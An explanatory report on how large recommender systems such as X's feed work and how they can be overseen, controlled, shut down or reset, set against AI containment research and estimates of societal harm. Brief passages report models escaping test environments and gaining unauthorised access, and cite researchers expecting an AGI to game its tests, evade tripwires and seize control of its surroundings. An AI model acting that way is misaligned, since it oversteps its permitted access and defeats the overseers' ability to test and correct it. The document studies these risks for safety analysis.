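# Oversight and control of large-scale recommender systems

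## How a recommender system works, and what oversight and control mean

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts, songs or products, for each user from a pool too large to browse. On TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and X, a recommender fills the main feed, the scrolling column that appears when someone opens the app. Hundreds of millions of people get much of their news and entertainment from such feeds. Overseeing and controlling a recommender means finding out what it shows to whom and with what effect, and being able to change or stop it. Companies do this for their own systems, while auditors, regulators and courts try to do it from outside. The work is difficult partly because the system runs all the time and its users' reactions keep changing it.

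Early social networks listed posts newest first, which anyone could understand. Chris Meserole's *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*, published by Brookings, explains that this stopped working as networks grew, because the newest posts were less and less likely to be the interesting ones and people who wanted an audience flooded the feed to stay at the top. Developers then wrote rules by hand (if Nicole likes Dia's posts more than anyone else's, show Dia's latest first), but each rule relied on a guess about what users want, and the number of rules kept growing. Every major platform now uses machine learning instead, which produces models that nobody can read. Around 2022, the model behind Facebook's feed had 12 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

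### From request to feed

X is the easiest service to follow step by step because the company has published much of its code, but not the parts that predict whether a post breaks its rules. The accompanying description (X, 2026) covers a single request for the "For You" feed, the app's default.

When a user opens the app, the system first fetches the user's recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts they follow. The next stage, retrieval, narrows the pool of posts to a set of candidates small enough to examine one by one. Some candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows. The rest come from accounts the user doesn't follow, and X finds these with two neural networks. One turns the user's history into a list of numbers, the other turns each post into another list, and the system picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

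The system measures how well a post matches a user by taking the dot product of their two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. With lists of two numbers, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and a post at (0.8, 0.2) give 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, while a post at (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.18 and ranks lower. The small demonstration model that X released uses lists of 256 numbers. Training determines what the entries stand for, without anyone labeling them "football" or "politics".

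Retrieval discards almost everything. On X, it narrows more than 100 million posts to about 1,500, according to Business Today's *Decoding X's algorithm*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the code that X released in August 2026, puts the number of remaining posts at a few thousand. A post that retrieval misses cannot appear, however well it would have ranked.

Next the system filters out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts or with keywords the user has muted. The ranking model then predicts how the user will react to each remaining post. It handles each post separately, so a post's predictions do not depend on which others are in the batch. This also lets X store the scored posts and reuse them if the user refreshes within three minutes.

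By the blogger's count, 50 posts remain after ranking and 35 reach the screen. The extra 15 can fill any gaps left by a final check, after ranking, for deleted posts, spam and violent material. Other services run such checks earlier. In the general scheme Brookings describes, the company screens the inventory before retrieval starts. X inserts advertisements last, and it may move ordinary posts so that no advertisement appears next to something the advertiser would object to.

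### The score

Between the predictions and the order of the feed stands a short piece of arithmetic. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a fixed number, the ranking weight for that reaction, and adds the products:

score = w1 × P(like) + w2 × P(reply) + w3 × P(repost) + ...

Reactions the company wants more of have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The ranking model learns from data how likely each reaction is, but people choose the weights. X stores them as plain numbers in a configuration file.

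The example below uses one post and one reader. The weights are X's from August 2026, as reported in Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* (with the "not interested" weight rounded to −43). The probabilities are invented.

| Reaction | Weight | Predicted probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | +0.0500 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.02 | +0.1000 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | +0.0100 |
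| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.002 | −0.0864 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.0234 |
| **Score** | | | **+0.0502** |

This reader is five times as likely to like the post as to reply to it, yet the chance of a reply adds twice as much to the score. The score is more sensitive to the predictions at the bottom of the table. If the predicted chance of a report rises from one in 10,000 to four in 10,000, the score falls to −0.02.

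*A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the weights multiply predictions about one reader, and that the formula contains no count of the likes or reports a post has already received. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which circulated among X users, is therefore wrong. They got the figure by dividing the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5. Reports carry a huge weight largely because they are so rare that their predicted probability would otherwise barely affect the sum.

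X then multiplies the score by 0.75 if the reader does not follow the author, which would bring the post above down to about 0.038. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a third keeps 43.75%. X moves posts with a negative total into a narrow range just above zero, below all other posts. Finally, it spreads out similar posts.

These numbers change often. When Twitter (now X) first published ranking code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that platforms change their weights frequently. Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each code release with an AI model's help, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December, in four steps. The 0.002 in the table would now lower the post's score by 0.111 instead of 0.086.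 The December release changed 211 files. Companies also retrain the ranking model often, because a model trained on old behaviour gets worse at picking fresh posts. The version of a recommender that someone evaluates may therefore be replaced within a few weeks.

### The feedback loop

Suppose the reader does reply. Within minutes the reply becomes part of the reader's recent history, which the system uses for retrieval and ranking at the next request, so the next feed can change without any retraining. Later the reply becomes training data, as one more example of that kind of reader replying to that kind of post, and the next version of the model will predict slightly differently for similar readers. This cycle, in which recommendations shape behaviour and the behaviour becomes training data for later recommendations, is called the feedback loop.

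People can't react to posts they never see, so without some correction a ranking model gets plenty of evidence about the kinds of post it already ranks highly and hardly any about the rest. X's code can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed, partly to find out how people respond to it.

It is harder to establish how the loop behaves with real users, but there is some evidence from X. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reported in August 2026 on a study of 715 American users, who filled in a questionnaire about their values and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's stated values. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, attributed this to replies, which make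 up under 7% of interactions but are weighted far more heavily than likes, so a user who replies to an infuriating post gets more like it.

The researchers measured the clash of values, but not the anger or the loop running through it, which are their explanation. The explanation is a good one because Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, backed the main part of it. He posted that the reply prediction was the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait (posts made to provoke anger), and that X had been aware of it. X had not formally responded to the study when Engadget wrote about it.

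Creators are also part of the loop. Once they learn that replies count heavily, some write posts designed to attract them, and the model then trains on many such posts. In November 2026 X added labels for these posts so that the system could stop counting their predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm from the public code that the final setting needed for this was on.

### Oversight and control

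Laws and standards for AI call for "human oversight" and "control" together. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to distinguish them. They start from research on company boards, where control means "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight means watching what others do, with or without intervening afterwards. Applied to AI, control covers technical and operational measures, taken before or during a system's operation, that aim to prevent failures. Oversight either happens after the event or is part of management and governance, and it detects failures, corrects them, or gives someone a reason to avoid future ones.

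Oversight is observing and evaluating a system, with or without the power to change it, and control is the ability to start, constrain, change or stop what it does. Because a feed runs continuously, it makes sense to define "before" and "after" relative to a single request. An engineer who sets a weight this morning is exercising control over tonight's feeds, while someone who studies last week's feeds is doing oversight.

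A feed has to appear within about a second, so no employee can approve it first. Manheim and Homewood use a car's fuel injection as their example of a process too fast for a person to supervise as it happens, and the same is true of a feed request. People can still set limits in advance and review the totals afterwards.

Whether a check counts as control also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. X's final check for spam and violence is an outside correction if the system is only the ranking model, but a form of control if the system includes everything that determines what the user sees. Manheim and Homewood allow either description, provided that the operator states which one applies and what the check is for.

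A company can have oversight or control of a recommender system without having both. X's ranking formula multiplies the probability of a reply by a single weight, so an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. If staff measure the angry replies and find that they bring people more of the posts that provoked them, the staff have oversight. But if they can adjust only the overall reply weight, they cannot reduce quarrels without also reducing friendly conversations, so they have no real control over the problem. If an engineer at another company can change that weight from 5 to 20 for every user in an afternoon, but nobody measures what people then see, that company has control of the ranking without oversight of its effects.

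X's position in the summer of 2026 was closer to the first case, until the company found a more targeted adjustment. It raised the reply weight only for original posts between people who follow each other. Bier called this a 15-fold boost, but the published code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, a fourfold increase.

The second imaginary company can turn the dial whenever it likes, but it lacks control as defined in control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines. Control in that sense requires a known system and enough feedback about what the system is doing. Without a gauge, the company can only interfere. Manheim and Homewood hold that oversight meant to prevent harm, in turn, always needs some control, because an alarm prevents nothing unless someone who hears it can act.

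### Contained and distributed systems

Much of the thinking about how to keep AI safe starts from a contained, or boxed, system, which runs in a restricted environment with few channels to the world and someone watching each of them. An example would be a model tested on a computer without an internet connection, whose answers only a handful of staff read. Such an environment is usually called a sandbox. Manheim and Homewood class it as a technical control and say that it depends on, among other things, a fully specified environment.

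A recommender is a distributed system in the sense that it acts on the world through millions of users at once. Meta (2026) counted 3.64 billion people a day on its apps in September 2026. That total includes WhatsApp, which is mainly for messages, so not all of them were scrolling a feed, but even a fraction of it is a very large number of people.

Here "distributed" describes where a recommender's effects fall, regardless of where its computers are. Computer scientists use the word for a program that runs across many connected machines. One company controls X's recommender, and changing one number in a configuration file can alter everybody's feed. By contrast, some chatbot developers release the weights, the file of trained parameters, for anyone to download. Each copy may have only one user, but the developer cannot monitor the copies, and anyone who has one can train away its safeguards.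 A recommender is far easier to change or switch off than those copies. But its owner cannot inspect its effects before they reach people, because all it does is show things to the public.

### The parties

The company that runs the recommender owns the code and the data and sets the weights, so it has most of the control. Users supply the reactions, and each has a little control over their own feed because they can mute, block and mark posts as unwanted. Creators make the items and depend on the ranking for their audience, so they study it; Mick's notes on the code are largely advice to them. ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) reports that advertisers supplied nearly all of Meta's $64.6 billion revenue in one quarter. Advertisers have no access to the weights, but X rearranges posts around their advertisements, which gives an idea of their influence.

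Auditors examine the system from outside the team that built it. Some work at the company's invitation, like the specialists X allowed to review its code before the August release, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Others, like Epstein's group, gather their own data from willing users. Regulators write and enforce rules, which companies may build into their software. X's code, for example, contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, and a comment above it quotes the relevant statute. Courts deal with harm that people say has already happened. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to about $18.59 billion to settle litigation by 52 attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health.

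## Which methods for containing an AI system work on a recommender

Researchers who study the risks of powerful AI have long proposed keeping it in a container while they test it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists the requirements for such a container. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system roughly as capable as a person at most tasks.) The developers must know every channel through which the system receives or sends information, and their logs must accurately record what it computed. Automatic checks must halt the system if it enters an area that is off limits. Repeating a test must give the same result, and tests that run side by side must not be able to exchange information. After testing, the developers must be able to return the hardware to a clean state.

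The tests that would show whether a capable system is safe to test may themselves be dangerous, but developers can still run them inside a container. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy's *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) presents containment as a temporary measure, for use while developers build systems that would not need it because they would have learned what people value and would accept correction.

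In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats boxing as one kind of "capability control", which means preventing bad outcomes by limiting what an AI can do instead of changing its goals. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, lists other kinds, including stunting, which restricts the system's abilities or information, and tripwires, which shut the system down if it crosses a set boundary. The summary compares these methods to slowing research, because they help while people look for something better.

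A company can do only part of its testing of a recommender before releasing it. It can try a new ranking model on stored records, but it learns how the feed affects people by showing it to them. Some containment methods still work on recommenders.

| Method | What it does for a contained system | What happens on a recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Only a few trusted people can interact with the system | Fails, because reaching the public is the product |
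| Narrow output | The system can only pick from a list of safe answers | Carries over in part: a feed is a selection from a list, but the public writes the list |
| Limited capability | Developers withhold abilities or information | Carries over, but a weak system can still do harm |
| Monitoring with automatic stops | A check halts the system at a set boundary | Carries over for sudden faults, less so for slow harm |
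| Shutdown | Someone turns the machine off | Technically easy, commercially and politically costly |
| Reset | Developers restore a clean state | Restores the software but not the people who used it |

### Isolation

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety Cases* that a developer defending isolation as a safety measure must show that the system can influence the world only through a small number of intended channels, and that it cannot do anything unacceptable through them. They rate isolation as practical and potentially strong, but weak in scalability.

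A recommender nearly meets the requirement about channels, because the ordered list of posts is practically its only route to the world. But the harms that people attribute to feeds, such as steering readers towards posts that anger them, come through that intended channel while the system works as its engineers built it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), in its review of the boxing literature, reports the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that a truly leakproof AI system is "impossible, or at least pointless". A leakproof feed would be pointless even if it were possible, because closing the channel would end the service.

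The same review describes a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm people. The proof concerns arbitrary programs, so a developer might still establish that a particular one is harmless, but would need to work out its consequences without letting it affect anyone. A recommender's consequences depend on how millions of people react to it and to each other, which is much harder to simulate than the recommender's code.

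### Narrow output

The boxing literature calls an AI that can only answer questions an Oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly boxed Oracle affects the world through its answers. They give news aggregators as a primitive example already in use, calling them "very weak manipulative Oracles" because they deliver news that reinforces the reader's opinions. The paper offers no measurements, and the study of 715 American users found that X's algorithm instead amplified posts that clashed with users' values. The comparison holds in either case, since the selection alone affects the reader.

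Armstrong and O'Rourke's "low-bandwidth" Oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its developers believe to be safe. At first sight a feed fits this description, because the recommender picks from posts that already exist and writes nothing itself. It does convey far more information, though. Their worked example supposes that developers trust messages of up to 5 bits, enough to choose among 32 answers. With X's reported figures of about 1,500 candidates and 35 posts on the screen, the number of bits in one feed is

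log₂(1500 × 1499 × ... × 1466) ≈ 369

and the system produces another such message whenever a user refreshes.

The contents of the list are a bigger obstacle, because someone has to make sure that every entry is safe. On a social network, the public adds entries faster than any staff could read them, though filters remove some of the worst. Entries that are safe individually may also be unsafe together. For example, fifty dieting videos in a row might harm a teenager even if one would not. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against combining the answers of several Oracles for this reason.

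They also require that the Oracle's reward depend only on its next answer. If the reward depended on the state of the world many answers later, the Oracle might give a series of answers that each look harmless but together lead to a dangerous outcome. X's published formula roughly meets this condition, because it adds up the predicted reactions to a single post. Other companies look further ahead. *GenRec* (2026), for example, describes a Netflix ranker designed to "optimize long-term user satisfaction". That may well be better for viewers than maximizing the next click. But a system can raise long-term satisfaction either by finding what people like or by making them easier to please, and a reward that covers only the next item leaves much less room for making them easier to please. This safety condition for Oracles therefore conflicts with a goal that many people want recommenders to have.

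According to Armstrong and O'Rourke, the worst questions for a low-bandwidth Oracle are ones where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. "Which post will people reply to?" is one such question, since nobody replies to a post they haven't seen. Their other design, the counterfactual Oracle, deals with this problem by hiding a small random share of the answers from everyone. An automated system later compares those answers with what happens and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. The Oracle gets no reward for answers people read, so it learns to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

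They tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When investors and customers saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6, and for which the network predicted 6, therefore made

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

The network's error fell to zero on the hidden predictions but not on the published ones. If it had learned from the published cases instead, it would have settled on a self-fulfilling prediction of 10.5, the solution to p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p. The network would then look perfectly accurate, and measuring its accuracy would not reveal that it was raising the company's profit by 75%. Ordinary recommenders learn from published cases, because they train on reactions to what they showed.

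Platforms cannot simply switch their recommenders to the counterfactual design, because a recommendation that nobody sees produces no reaction to learn from. They can instead show some posts for reasons other than a high predicted score and learn from the responses. X does this to a small extent by boosting posts from little-seen authors.

### Limited capability

Bostrom argues that if stunting, which means limiting an AI's abilities or information, makes an AI weak enough to be safe, it may also make it too weak to be useful, and that a strong AI might infer a great deal from little information. Recommenders largely avoid this problem because they are useful while being good at only one thing. Their operators can limit them further by withholding data, such as a user's location, or by keeping a type of post out of the candidate pool.

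A recommender doesn't need to be very capable to cause harm. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose some control because of an AI far below superintelligence, and without the AI gaining any. Someone who opens an app to answer one message and looks up forty minutes later has lost a little control, even if the system only predicted which videos people finish. The definition is very broad, since a noisy neighbour could also keep someone from what they planned to do that evening, but it explains why making a recommender less capable might not make it less harmful.

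Companies are building recommenders on large language models. Google's researchers tested *PLUM* (2025), a method for adapting such a model to recommendation, on YouTube's production setup. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, added a language model from the Qwen family to its recommender, OneRec. OneRec had already replaced the separate retrieval and ranking stages with one model that generates the whole list. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) puts OneRec's running cost at 10.6% of the older design's, so other companies have a strong reason to copy it. A company that does so can no longer filter posts between retrieval and ranking, which is where X removes posts from muted accounts and posts the user has already seen.

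A more capable model does not necessarily produce a wider range of outputs. Netflix's ranker contains a language model, but it ranks a set of catalogue items in one pass and can't write to the viewer. For recommenders of this kind, the narrow output is the more dependable limit because it stays in place when the company swaps in a stronger model.

### Monitoring with automatic stops

Babcock and colleagues stress in their guidelines that disconnecting a machine from the internet does not protect its monitoring systems or the integrity of the tests. Monitoring is separate from isolation, so a company that cannot isolate its recommender can still monitor it.

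Monitoring a recommender is in one respect easier than monitoring a contained AGI. Babcock and colleagues require that an AGI be unable to remove its tripwires or inspect them in detail, since it might try to evade them. Nobody has shown that a ranking model represents its monitors at all, and it does not write the logs that staff rely on. The company can count reports, blocks and departures across millions of feeds and automatically halt a change when any total passes a limit.

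The harder part of using a tripwire on a recommender is deciding where to set the limit. In a container, a tripwire can guard a part of the computer that the system has no legitimate reason to use, so a single crossing can raise the alarm. People on a social network constantly report posts and quarrel, so an alarm there has to respond to a rate, and somebody has to decide what rate is too high. A fault that doubled the number of reports overnight would set it off. But if a feed made its users slightly more hostile to each other every month for two years, there would be no sudden jump to detect, and the usual measures of engagement might even improve.

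Repeating a test is also harder. Engineers can rerun an old request and get the same feed if the company has kept the right version of the model and its inputs, but they can't observe how the reader would have reacted to a different feed at the time.

### Shutdown

Switching the system off works on a recommender. The science writer Brian Clegg, reviewing Bostrom's book, wondered whether it had given enough thought to this method, including shutting down the power station if necessary. A US law of April 2024 ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app because of security concerns, and TikTok went offline in the United States late on January 18, 2025. Tomé, in *The fall and rise of TikTok (traffic)*, reports that look-ups of TikTok's web addresses at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, quickly fell by as much as 85% from the week before.

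The shutdown lasted 14 hours. President-elect Donald Trump promised to pause the law and shield the companies that supported TikTok from liability, according to OPB's *TikTok is back online in the U.S.* (2025), and firms such as Oracle and Akamai then restored the service. By noon on January 20, look-ups were only 12% below their earlier level. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *TikTok thanks Trump after it begins restoring service to US users* (2025), TikTok cited more than 170 million Americans and 7 million small businesses. The figures are the company's own, but they give an idea of how many people a politician offends by leaving such a service switched off.

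On January 19, searches for alternatives to TikTok, mainly the Chinese app RedNote, were already 291% higher than a week earlier. Shutting down one recommender can therefore move some of its users to another that the authorities may have less influence over.

Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores, and hosting companies withdrew their support, all without needing access to its code. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) distinguishes confinement, which developers build into an AI system, from containment, which also includes measures outside the system, such as enforcement. Its definitions concern AI that could seize a decisive advantage over everyone else, but the distinction is useful for weaker systems too. A recommender cannot function in full confinement, but app stores, hosting companies and courts can still contain it from outside.

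Shutting down a social media platform can have far worse political consequences than it did in the United States. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked several platforms that had missed a deadline to register. Reuters' *A look at the anti-corruption protests that ended Nepal's social media ban* (2025) reports that security forces killed 19 people and injured more than 100 in the protests that followed, and that the government lifted the ban. The block triggered the protests, but the protesters were also angry about corruption, so not all of the deaths should be attributed to the block.

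Both governments cut off whole services, including people's messages, contacts and sales. A company can take the much milder step of switching off the ranking and listing posts newest first. Most of the service would survive, but the problems that led networks to adopt ranking would return, and the company would lose engagement and advertising revenue. It therefore has good commercial reasons to avoid even this partial shutdown, even if it would take engineers little work.

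### Reset

After each test in a container, the developers wipe the machine so that the next test starts from the same state. A recommender's operator can likewise reload last month's model and weights, but the restored software will be working on different inputs.

Suppose a faulty change has shown people too many quarrels for a month. Users have replied to them, and those replies are now in the histories that retrieval and ranking use. Users may also have followed new accounts, whose posts will keep turning up as candidates. If the company retrains the model without removing that month's data, the fault will influence the new version. Creators who found an audience by provoking arguments have no reason to stop straight away. The company can delete or discount data, but it cannot restore anyone's opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026)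 found that switching the algorithmic feed off did not undo the political effects of switching it on.

### What central operation makes easier

A recommender looks badly controlled compared with a sealed laboratory machine, but it is better controlled than a language model that anyone can download. Its operator can change it for everybody within hours, while no one can recall the downloaded copies of a language model. Nobody could make such a model disappear the way TikTok did for 14 hours.

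Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by how much they burden a system's development and use. A light measure is about as burdensome for developers as using a software library, a medium one noticeably compromises performance or ease of development, and a heavy one severely hinders the system's use or development. Isolation would be as heavy as possible for a recommender. A new ranking weight, an extra filter or an alarm on the rate of reports is light, at least in engineering terms, and can be applied quickly because the recommender is run centrally. These measures become heavy if they greatly reduce engagement.

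The technology writer Kevin Kelly, quoted as a sceptic in *Superintelligence 13*, sees AI control as ordinary engineering, in which people who dislike an AI's decisions will change its algorithms and keep correcting them. Many safety researchers doubt this for systems that might resist correction. Babcock and colleagues expect that an AGI aware of being tested would probably want to pass the test and, if it could, to take control of its surroundings. No one has found such motives in a recommender, so Kelly's view fits recommenders fairly well. Resistance to changing a recommender comes from people, such as creators who would lose their audience, users who like what they get, and managers with revenue targets. Kelly expected most of the friction to come from disagreement about what is appropriate.

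The operator also has an enormous amount of data. A former engineer on music recommendations at a large technology company says his team fed many carefully chosen signals into a fairly small neural network, and data scientists wrote the formula that combined its predictions. The team tested every adjustment by giving it to some users and comparing them with others, and regarded a 0.5% gain in a secondary measure as a major win. He says such a system is practically transparent to its builders compared with a language model, and that only the social side effect of maximising engagement was hard to predict.

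He left a couple of years before writing, and the technology has changed since. X's 2026 recommender runs on a version of Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and its developers say they removed "every single hand-engineered feature", according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Carefully chosen signals of that kind made the music system readable. X's staff can still read the ranking weights, but not the reasons behind the predictions those weights multiply.

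A recommender can be transparent to its builders and still opaque to everyone else. *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the complaint that users and regulators can neither steer recommenders towards what they want nor audit them. The engineer's exception for social side effects is the more troubling part of his account, because outsiders most want to know about these effects, and he says even the people with all the data found them hard to predict.

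### Few leading AI models stay in a box

Isolation fails for recommenders for the same commercial reason that it fails for other AI systems. More than a billion people use AI, and the leading models browse the web, run code and work inside other companies' software, so they are contained, at best, during one stage of their development. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that fifteen years ago sceptics assumed developers would let a powerful AI talk only to trained gatekeepers. The page, co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for decades, argues that a fully sealed AI is "safe, but useless", and that companies give their models access to the internet and to people's email because access makes money.

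Like a recommender, a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers affects millions of people, but one company can change or withdraw it for all of them. The clearer distinction is between systems that a company keeps on its own machines and models that anyone can download.

Containment can fail even during testing. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart in the summer of 2026 that models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and both companies paused some evaluations.

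By autumn, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that in internal tests these were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release them safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

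Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility begins in training and covers how it uses models itself. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), for example, the company had in August described a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. Staff used it heavily for coding, for agentic work (tasks of many steps that a model carries out with little supervision) and for generating data. Keeping a model internal greatly reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but it does not contain the model's effects. If staff use its code and data in products or to train other models, it affects people who have never had access to it.

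Another proposed compromise is to let outsiders use the strongest models only through products for business, science or mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes this as an alternative to releasing the models' full capabilities, and also reports researchers' warning that internal testing and use carry their own risks. This is a looser version of the narrow output channel. AI companies can adopt it because a language model can be worth running even if it only writes code for a few thousand employees or proves theorems for mathematicians. A social media recommender that only the company's staff could use would earn nothing, and the company would learn little about how the feed affects everyone else.

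## Estimating the harm to society and comparing it with that of contained AI

A company cannot keep its feed away from the public, so how much effort is worth putting into controlling the feed depends on how much harm it does. That harm is hard to add up because it may be slight for most users and serious for a few. Harm from a contained AI system is also hard to estimate, but because the worst failures have never happened.

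### A small harm to many people

The simplest estimate multiplies four numbers:

harm = people exposed × share affected × severity × duration

Severity is the fraction of their quality of life that affected people lose, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Health economists measure the result in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health.

Suppose a feed has 200 million users and gives 0.1% of them a lasting sleep problem. That is 200,000 people. If the problem costs each of them a tenth of their quality of life for six months, the loss is

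200,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10,000 QALYs

These inputs are invented, and very different ones can give the same total. If 10% of the users each lost a thousandth of their quality of life for six months, the loss would also be 10,000 QALYs, but hardly any of them would notice. The formula counts 20 million imperceptible losses as equal to 200,000 cases of insomnia, though some people would deny that they are equally bad.

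Suppose a laboratory keeps a model in a sandbox, and the model's escape would cause a disaster that killed 10 million people, each of whom would otherwise have lived another 40 years. The loss would be 400 million life-years, and the expected loss per year is that figure times the yearly chance of the disaster.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected loss per year (life-years) | Compared with the feed's 10,000 |
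|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 400 | 25 times smaller |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,000 | 2.5 times smaller |
| 1 in 40,000 | 10,000 | equal |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 | 4 times larger |
| 1 in 1,000 | 400,000 | 40 times larger |

Whether the feed or the laboratory is worse depends on the assumed chance of disaster. The feed is worse if that chance is 1 in 100,000, and the laboratory is worse if it is 1 in 10,000, but there is no record of past disasters with which to distinguish these two chances. The size of the disaster matters just as much. A disaster that killed all 8 billion people alive would match the feed's harm at a yearly chance of 1 in 32 million, even without counting the generations who would never be born.

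Expected losses also don't show how the harm is spread over time. The feed causes a loss of about 10,000 QALYs every year, while the laboratory will probably cause no losses for decades but might then cause the loss of 400 million life-years at once. Anyone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes should give the laboratory's risk more weight than its expected loss in the table.

The numbers for the feed may be just as wrong, but people can measure them, at least in principle. Some users would sleep badly even without the feed, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Suppose 1% of people would have the problem anyway and the feed raises this to 1.1%. To detect the increase by the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need about 163,000 people in each of two groups. A large platform could run an experiment that size, but few academics could. If all 5,000 people in a smaller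 study used the feed, it would cause about five extra cases, too few to distinguish from chance. Published experiments are therefore much better at measuring small shifts in the average user than serious harm to one user in a thousand.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues measured average shifts of this kind, mostly in political opinion. They ran their experiment without X's involvement, recruiting active American users of the platform through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. They randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic "For You" feed or to the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Participants earned a few dollars for staying on their assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the surveys at the start and end.

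About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the study, which let the researchers run two experiments at once. Roughly half of the 1,206 people who started without the algorithm switched it on, and roughly half of the 3,759 who started with it switched it off. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who didn't.

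| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that matter to Republicans (inflation, immigration, crime) | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm off produced only changes small enough to be chance. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. If 100 people stood in a line from most liberal to most conservative, a shift of that size would take someone from the middle to about 55th place.

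Switching the algorithm on had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The estimate for the two combined was −0.004 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Well-being didn't change measurably either.

The researchers attribute the asymmetry to people continuing to follow accounts they found through the algorithm. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one showed 58% fewer posts from news organizations and 27% more from political activists, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. After the seven weeks, the chronological feed these people would see contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left it. Someone who turns the algorithm off may therefore keep reading much of what it selected.

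But the researchers inferred the asymmetry by comparing two groups of people, as nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again. The group that started on the chronological feed was older, better educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the data to make the groups alike on such traits left the result unchanged, though the groups could still differ in personality. The changes in opinion also came mainly from Republicans and independents. The experiment shows that a feed can shift opinion within weeks, but X has since replaced the 2023 algorithm, so today's feed may have a larger or smaller effect.

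These results are hard to put into the harm formula. For every million people who switched the algorithm on, about 55,000 would come to think the Trump investigations unacceptable, but there is no agreed severity for that change, and Trump's supporters would count it as a benefit. One could object that no company should have the power to move the opinions of so many voters in any direction, but QALYs do not measure that power.

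### The Meta experiments of 2020

Before the X study, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms have little effect on political attitudes. That evidence came from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 US election. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), states that the academics chose the questions and had the final say over what they wrote. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not censor findings.

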